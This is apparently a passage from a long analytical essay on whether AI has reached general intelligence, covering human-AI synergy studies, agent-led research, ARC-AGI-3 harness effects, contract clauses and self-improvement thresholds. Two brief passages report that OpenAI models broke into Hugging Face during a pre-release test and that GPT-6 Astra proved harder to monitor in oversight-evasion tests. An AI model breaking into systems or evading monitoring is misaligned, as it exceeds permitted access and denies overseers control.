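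The same three researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all about generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 70 per cent of those without it. But only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. In those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, with a g of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

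An amplifier would not produce that loss, because it could do nothing by itself and the pair would always beat it. A perfect substitute would not produce it either, because people could match it by passing on its answers. The loss shows that people and AI often interfered with each other. Someone may overrule a correct answer from an AI that is more accurate than they are, or accept a wrong answer from one that is less accurate. Such a system can do the task without its user, but the user doesn't know when to rely on it.

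AI also helped people most where it was stronger than they were, which fits a substitute better than an amplifier. This was mainly in decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, where AI alone clearly outperformed people. In tasks that involved creating something, AI alone and people alone did about equally well. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns may have other causes, because the experiments differed in many ways at once.

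The 2026 figures have other weaknesses. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. If a newer model is further ahead of its users, the 2024 pattern suggests that their interference would do more harm.

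People can learn to interfere less. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the experiments from the 2024 analysis and argues that people need feedback, such as whether each decision was right, to learn when to rely on the AI. Without it, the experiments may be testing beginners and so understate how well people could use AI. People and AI can also do better together without such training. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to guess a hidden word and could see the best guess made before theirs. Groups that mixed people and AI did better than groups of only people or only AI.

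### An ability the unaided score misses

The amplifier test compares people's assisted scores with their unaided scores, but solving problems with AI may take a different ability from solving them alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) studied 667 people and estimated each person's ability alone and ability with AI separately, jointly with the difficulty of each question. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised them by 23. Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities were distinct, and that people who were better at working out what others think did better with AI but no better alone.

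So people who translate better unaided may score hardly any higher with assistance, but assisted scores may still differ a good deal between someone who explains what the letters are for and someone who just pastes them in.

*A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* reports an early experiment in which 50 people who couldn't program used GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, to produce software about as well as programmers did. Neither they nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone. The model replaced the skill of writing code, but someone still had to describe what the program should do and notice when it didn't do it. Newer models can do much more of this themselves, so the result is a poor guide to them.

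### How much direction long tasks need

Most of these experiments used short tasks, where someone had already decided what needed doing. On tasks that take days, people may contribute mainly by choosing the problem and stopping work that isn't making progress. AI companies have begun to publish figures about this from their own research.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is for August and is based on an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also find the problem and decide what work to do, but Anthropic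 found no work at that level. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so close human direction was still the most common arrangement.

Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledges that its own models did the rating. The rise since February is large enough that it is probably real. But a task can count as AI-led even if a person thought of it, described it in one well-chosen sentence and later rejected the first two attempts. On the view that the models are amplifiers, the ability may lie in that sentence and those rejections.

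OpenAI reported in the same month that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents had completed successfully in the preceding six months had needed a person to step in at least once. It also reported that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision about what to study takes a few lines, while the code to carry it out may take thousands.

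The number of interventions doesn't settle the matter either, because telling an agent where to find a file and telling it that its whole approach is wrong each count as one intervention. OpenAI could learn more by applying the amplifier test to its own staff, with new recruits and its best researchers using agents on the same tasks. If the agents succeeded about as often for the recruits, they would be substitutes for research skill at those tasks. If they succeeded much more often for the best researchers, the interventions would be supplying something important.

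In OpenAI's November report, researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, but there were some exceptions. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that some of the researchers responsible for the first stage of GPT-6.2 Astra's training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

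The same report contains evidence of substitution at a lower level. Of 28 researchers, 27 would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. Infobae also reports that the average researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices, 62 per cent more than in September. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that test scores may not reflect how far AI research is automated. One measure they suggest instead is the share of research spending that goes on capital. But companies would also spend more on agents that were good amplifiers, so this measure can show how much researchers rely on AI but not what they contribute.

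### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do when nobody directs them. Researchers supplied the questions behind two of their own unpublished papers: one about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about how to detect when new data differs from what a model can handle. Because the papers were not public, the agents could not look up the findings. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The researchers then graded the result on a scale from 1 to 6.

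The agents handled all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. In one case the agent tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no working signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

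The agents' first ideas were much like those the human authors had started with, but they went wrong in deciding what to do next. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, usually after a small test that could not have settled the matter. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They also had AI reviewers criticise their drafts. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

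This looks like a substitute for engineering skill that still needs someone else's research judgment. A supervisor who said on the first day that the test was too small might have rescued either project. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they gave no advice about the research, so their study can't show how much a good supervisor would have added or whether a mediocre one would have done as well.

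Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders also had their own preferred answers to the questions. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, reproduced nearly all the failures, so the first harness probably didn't cause them. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, though, and the AI reviewers' criticisms suggest one way agents might improve. If reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could reward agents for work that passes. But since both papers were bad, the study doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise a good one.

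### One model, two scores

A model's apparent ability can come from the software around it, called the harness, as well as from the user. In the Kirgis study, a harness gave the agents their tools. In tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7 per cent to 99.9 per cent.

Players of ARC-AGI-3's small games have to work out the rules and goals for themselves and then plan how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scoring compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people needed. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

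ARC Prize's Standard harness provides the same minimal interface for every company's models. It wipes the model's private reasoning after each move, but the model can write notes to itself and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter instead uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, which keep the reasoning and condense the record when it gets too long. Neither harness contains information about how to win the games.

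ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two scores usually quoted therefore come from different settings, but the gap is nearly as large when both use the maximum setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter's 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7 per cent, partly because the model didn't have to work out the same game again on every turn.

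OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness and 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI concluded that testers should use the same settings as its customers, because a test that discards the model's memory underrates the model.

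ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but it uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. It calls Astra's results a major milestone and says that with the adapter Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most real problems, have fixed rules and definite goals.

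Some people who regard the models as tools conclude instead that the software around a model makes the model look more intelligent than it is. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* calls this a "harness illusion". For example, language models used to miscount how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and newer chatbots can pass such questions to a small program that counts letters. The essay says that the models never learned to count, and that designers built systems in which they no longer had to.

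The amplifier test also applies here if we treat the model as the harness's user. A harness that counts letters is a substitute, because once a question reaches the counting program, a weak model will get the answer right as often as a strong one. If the model recognises that the question needs counting, though, it contributes some of the capacity. The memory features look more like an amplifier. A harness that played the games itself would have helped both models about equally, but with these features GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent and Astra nearly 100. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Sol played the public games and Astra a partly private set, but different games are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

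TNW's headline, which credits the harness and not the model, is too simple. The 99.9 per cent score required both Astra and a memory, and it can't be divided between them any more than a rectangle's area can be divided between its width and its height. But the illusion is a real danger when comparing models. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 in that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

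ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, then another to check these predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the joint work of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no scratch pad and could not run programs. That is a fair reason not to compare these scores with theirs. But Astra made the tools itself, and building a good tool for a new problem shows more ability than finding a ready-made one.

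### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and sets off too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

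"The Extended Mind" argues that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. The paper doesn't extend this to every reference book. Its main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to remember things. He has the notebook with him whenever he needs it, finds things in it easily, and trusts it without checking. He also wrote the entries himself, after accepting them as true.

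In the Standard harness, Astra is rather like Otto, because it loses its reasoning after every move and has to rely on its notes. With the adapter it is more like Inga, because its earlier reasoning is still available. At the maximum setting, it scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. So notes can be a poor replacement for memory even when they meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions, perhaps because nobody can tell in advance which details will matter. The people ARC Prize tested had no notebook but could use their memories, so the adapter seems fairer than the Standard harness for a comparison with people, and PRO-LONG goes further than either.

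If Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind, the case for counting a model's retained reasoning as part of its abilities is at least as strong, since the model produced that reasoning and uses it constantly. The case for counting a web search is weaker, because the model didn't write the pages and should check them before relying on them. The same is true of a lawyer who searches a legal database.

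The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument about Otto. They say that a thing can help someone think without being part of their thinking, and that Clark and Chalmers confuse the two. On their view, Otto's notebook is only a useful object, and one could likewise say that a harness only helps a model. But that requires deciding where the model ends. A person has a brain and a skull, whereas a language model has no obvious boundary of this kind. Even in a simple chat, ordinary software has to add each word to the text and feed the text back before the model can produce the next one, so the model could not finish a sentence without it. Anyone who doesn't credit the model with what it does using a memory has to explain why this software counts as part of the model and the memory doesn't.

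*An A.I. Tool's Intelligence does not Exist* also draws on Clark and Chalmers's idea of the extended mind, using it to support the tool view that a model has no intelligence of its own. On this account, a person and the model they use form a larger system, and the intelligence belongs to the whole, as the skill of steering a ship belongs to the crew together with their charts and instruments. The essay's evidence is that results depend heavily on how people phrase their requests. In one case, better prompts raised a medical system's accuracy from 80.1 to 99.6 per cent with no change to the model.

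That case shows that somebody's skill mattered, but not necessarily the user's. Once an expert has found a good prompt, a developer can build it into the software around the model, and a user who knows nothing about prompts gets the better answers. The essay also relies on the 2024 meta-analysis, which hardly fits its conclusion. The meta-analysis found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Researchers had to measure the AI's performance alone to make that comparison, and in many of the experiments it did better than people.

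Most users also don't treat a model as Otto treats his notebook. He trusts it automatically, whereas a careful lawyer checks a model's citations before she files them with a court. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, the model is therefore less like part of her memory and more like an assistant whose work she reviews. If she stopped checking, the model would come closer to being part of her mind, but she would contribute less to the result.

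## Whether there is a threshold to cross

It may seem odd to ask on what day general intelligence arrived, because models improve a little with each release and what they can do depends partly on their software and their users. People who ask have two different kinds of threshold in mind.

### Birthdays and boiling points

In most countries a person becomes an adult at eighteen. She is no more mature on her birthday than she was the day before, but she can now sign a contract, because lawmakers picked a point in a gradual process. This is a threshold by convention. Boiling is a causal threshold, a point past which things behave differently whether or not anyone has marked it. Heating water from 90 to 95 degrees only makes it hotter, but heating it past 100 turns it into steam, which can drive an engine.

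Conventional thresholds are still useful. A landlord can't assess the maturity of everyone who wants to sign a lease, but he can check a date of birth. For a convention to work, people have to accept the line and be able to tell when someone has crossed it.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that models would do an AI researcher's job by 2027 requires only an agreed definition of doing the job, and it could come true even if progress continued at the same rate before and after. Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion requires a causal threshold, because he expects progress to speed up sharply once AI systems can build better ones.

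Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point", since there is no reason to think people are the pinnacle of intelligence. As a claim about the scale of ability, this is probably right, and no scaling law has a kink at the human level. But people write the software and run the laboratories, so a machine that reached their level could still change what happens next by doing that work.

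### The clause about AGI

For almost seven years, a lot of money depended on a conventional threshold for AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed.

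The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which described AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Two companies in a dispute would have needed something easier to check. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, or about $100 billion.

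Notes from the Circus objects that a firm can earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call a mind, and that a translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. The figure is absurd as a definition of intelligence, but it made sense as a contract term because accountants can count profits and the investors would get what they were owed before Microsoft's rights ended. Altman kept the two uses apart in a footnote to *Three Observations*, where he wrote that he did not mean to alter or interpret the definitions that governed OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

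The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration. The companies also reduced the effects of a verdict by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. A verdict that AGI had been achieved would still end their revenue-sharing agreement and, if it came before the end of 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

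In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed. Two months later they replaced the agreement. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer that the AGI clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that there is no longer a panel and OpenAI has no formal duty to say whether it has reached AGI.

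Two companies kept very little of the charter's definition of AGI once they had to apply it. They first replaced it with a sum of money, then handed the decision to experts, and finally settled on calendar dates. But the end of the clause doesn't show that AGI is an incoherent idea, because contracts also replace terms for real things with measurements, as when insurers replace "bad weather" with millimetres of rain.

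### Declarations without an agreed line

Brockman made his declaration about four months later, when no payment to Microsoft depended on it. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he said at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler also quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Only days before, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang of Nvidia had fewer doubts and partly credited his own company's hardware for AGI's arrival, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*.

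AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also separates Astra's achievements from those of other OpenAI models. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The proof may be evidence that OpenAI is making rapid progress, but not that Astra could have found it.

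Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize would not call it an AGI. This position predated the score. Before Astra's release, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, had said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score would not mean AGI had arrived. He thought only that an unsolved test was strong evidence that it hadn't. Whether the test counts as unsolved also depends on the harness, since Astra missed more than a third of the available score in the standard one.

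By November some executives were talking about superintelligence instead. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on the 20th that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived but did not say which model he meant. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was slightly more cautious. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, meaning systems that could outperform the best people in virtually every field, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

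What Claude achieved is in doubt. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* says the Riemann hypothesis remains unsolved and describes a smaller result, in which an unreleased version of Claude attempted a proof and improved a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Even a confirmed proof would show superhuman ability in only one subject. LeCun replied to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

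Brockman, Huang and Musk may have good reasons for saying that AI has reached general intelligence, but there is no agreed threshold for it, so nobody else has to accept the one they use.

### When progress feeds itself

The main candidate for a causal threshold is AI that speeds up its own development. A pile of uranium shows how such a threshold can exist on a smooth scale. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If every 1,000 splits cause 980 more, the reaction dies away, falling from 1,000 splits per round to about 130 after a hundred rounds. If they cause 1,020 more, the number grows to over 7,000. Adding a little uranium can turn the first case into the second.

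For AI to take off in a similar way, each gain must make the next at least as easy. Suppose developers find a way to get the same results from half the computing power. They can now run more AI researchers on the same machines, so research goes faster. But they have also used up one of the easier improvements, so the next halving takes more work. Whether progress accelerates depends on which of these effects is larger. If research becomes s times as fast and the next halving takes d times as much work, then

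time for the next halving = time for the last one × d/s

The table shows what happens if the first halving takes 12 months and the two effects stay constant.

| Research speed after each gain (s) | Work for the next gain (d) | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
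| 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

In the first row, infinitely many gains would fit into five years, so something must eventually stop the process. Work that AI can't speed up might do so. Suppose a research project takes 50 hours of thinking and programming and 50 hours of waiting for experiments to run. If AI halves the first part, the project takes 75 hours instead of 100, so research is 1.33 times as fast. A second halving multiplies the speed by only 1.2, and a third by only 1.11. If each gain requires 1.15 times as much work as the one before, the first two gains speed up research enough for the next gain to come sooner, but the third does not, so progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

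Wang expects AI to carry out AI research on its own soon and to become "clearly superhuman" at improving itself. But he says specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation would remain the main constraints, and experimentation may be hard to speed up.

Cunningham and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough", though it was getting stronger. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. Amodei nevertheless claims that the process has begun. These statements can all be true, because AI can contribute to AI research without the feedback sustaining itself, just as atoms split in a pile of uranium too small to sustain a chain reaction. METR found in November that AI was speeding up the work at Anthropic. According to Fried, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models had played a significant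 role in supervising training. But Outlook India says that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without people.

Anthropic's finding is about the speed of research, but the feedback condition requires each gain to bring the next one sooner. A company could double its research speed once, with better programming agents for instance, and then continue steadily at the new pace. Strong feedback might also have started so recently that the total speed-up was still small. So the lack of a sustained doubling is only weak evidence against feedback now, although strong feedback should soon produce one. Rising test scores aren't enough to show feedback either, because companies have also been spending more on computing power. The clearest sign would be gains that came faster and faster while staff and computing power stayed the same.

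A self-sustaining process of AI improvement would not prove that AI is intelligent. Uranium can sustain a chain reaction without being intelligent, and people have long used lathes to make better lathes. Someone who thinks large models are tools could therefore still expect an intelligence explosion, though they would call it something else. Someone who thinks AGI has already arrived could expect progress to continue at its present rate.

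### Waiting for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because the effects of AI depend on when people adopt it and how they use it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they write that even in hindsight, we won't necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI. Developers first have to turn a capable model into a product, then users have to learn to work with it, and institutions may have to change their rules. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone knows the delay does harm. People can be slow to adopt even a free menu option. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, hardly anyone was using them until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

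They don't think self-improving AI would change this, since an AI that redesigned itself would still face obstacles in the outside world, such as the length of clinical trials and the need to persuade regulators. They also say that a technical breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, nor a disappointing model make anyone more sympathetic to it. Their view is therefore hard to test with the evidence most people argue about. It would be easier to test by looking at how long firms take to reorganise their work around a new model.

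Adoption matters less if a system can act without supervision. Letting a car steer saves little effort if the driver still has to watch the road, but if she can safely sleep, the car can carry freight all night. Similarly, one person can run only a limited number of agents if each needs help once an hour, but a company with enough computers could run thousands that needed no help. The point at which agents stop needing help would be a causal threshold for a particular job, though different jobs would reach it at different times.

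An unattended system may also affect people who never chose to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the risks of AI arise in deployment rather than development. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before their release. AI companies can also use AI in their own research without waiting for customers or most regulators. The argument from slow adoption is therefore weakest for AI research, where a causal threshold is most likely.

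Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people can keep such systems under control, which they don't think is particularly hard. The break-in shows that a leading company had not done so, though perhaps ordinary precautions would have been enough. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't reject every threshold. They plan to measure when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field, though they think this capability is necessary but not always sufficient for the transformation to happen. Measuring each field separately seems more useful than watching for one date when AGI arrives, because a hospital and a software company need to prepare for different things.

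### A limit on prediction

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

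Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next fragment as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Perplexity equals the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power of the average error that scaling laws describe. The errors of 1.937 and 1.814 in the earlier scaling example correspond to perplexities of 6.9 and 6.1, and under the same formula no model could get below 5.4. Perplexity falls toward that floor without a jump, so any threshold set on it would be a convention.

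Altman and Brockman want to base the first limit on a causal question, whether people can still monitor what the models do. Speed limits are similar, since speed varies continuously but the law picks a number that reflects how far a car travels before it can stop. Monitoring is already a pressing concern because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

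Perplexity may be the wrong measure to limit, however. It depends only on the model, so Astra's perplexity was the same in both of its main runs on ARC-AGI-3, even though the scores were far apart. A limit on perplexity would miss whatever the harness adds. The proposal also leaves open where to set the first limit, who would check that companies keep to it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. A day after the proposal appeared, Altman told a conference that he expected progress to speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard. This suggests he doesn't expect the first limit to slow progress much that year.

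### Who gains from the word

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that a vague threshold benefits the people who promise to cross it. Nobody can hold them to a promise that has no definite meaning, and in the meantime the promise attracts private investment and public money. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that AGI will solve climate change, so we should not worry about the emissions from building it. Hanna and Bender also think such promises helped motivate the ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025.

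The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because almost any sacrifice looks small beside a machine that is supposed to solve everything. It compares the present boom with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a programme that received a billion dollars of public money from the Reagan administration. That programme also relied on adding computing power and data, and it failed to meet its own goals.

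The critics are right that the people who use the term often gain from it. Huang sells the processors that Astra trained on, and the $100 billion definition followed directly from what investors were owed. These motives are a reason to give company declarations little weight and to check what the models can do, but the declarations may still be true. Motives can also affect the evidence, since companies choose which results to publish, so there is good reason to prefer tests that outsiders run.

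Hanna and Bender also describe a chatbot as a program that is proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words. Agüera y Arcas accepts that developers train models to do this, but told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. As of late 2026, the range of work that models can do supports his view more than theirs, at least on breadth.

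The AI Now Institute cites better evidence for doubt, a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Unlike the argument about motives, this bears on what the systems can become. But the survey dates from early 2025, well before GPT-6 Astra, and the respondents may have used different definitions of AGI.

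Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more concerned about research. They describe a "goal lottery", in which money, fashion or luck determine what researchers aim for, and cite the charter's focus on economic value as an example. They also warn of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a model for its flexibility still has to decide whether the model should read scans and who checks the readings. They would replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones.

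Whether this advice is right does not settle whether a given model has general ability. The advice could be right even if AGI is a clear concept and only a year away, since the hospital would still need reliable scan readings. And because researchers sometimes make useful discoveries while pursuing a badly defined goal, AGI could be a confused concept and the advice still wrong.

One of their own examples of a goal lottery is neural networks, which researchers neglected for decades for reasons that turned out to be mistaken. AGI was once out of fashion too. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase". Pursuing AGI could damage a career then, though it attracts billions of dollars now, so the case against AGI can't depend on who profits from the term.
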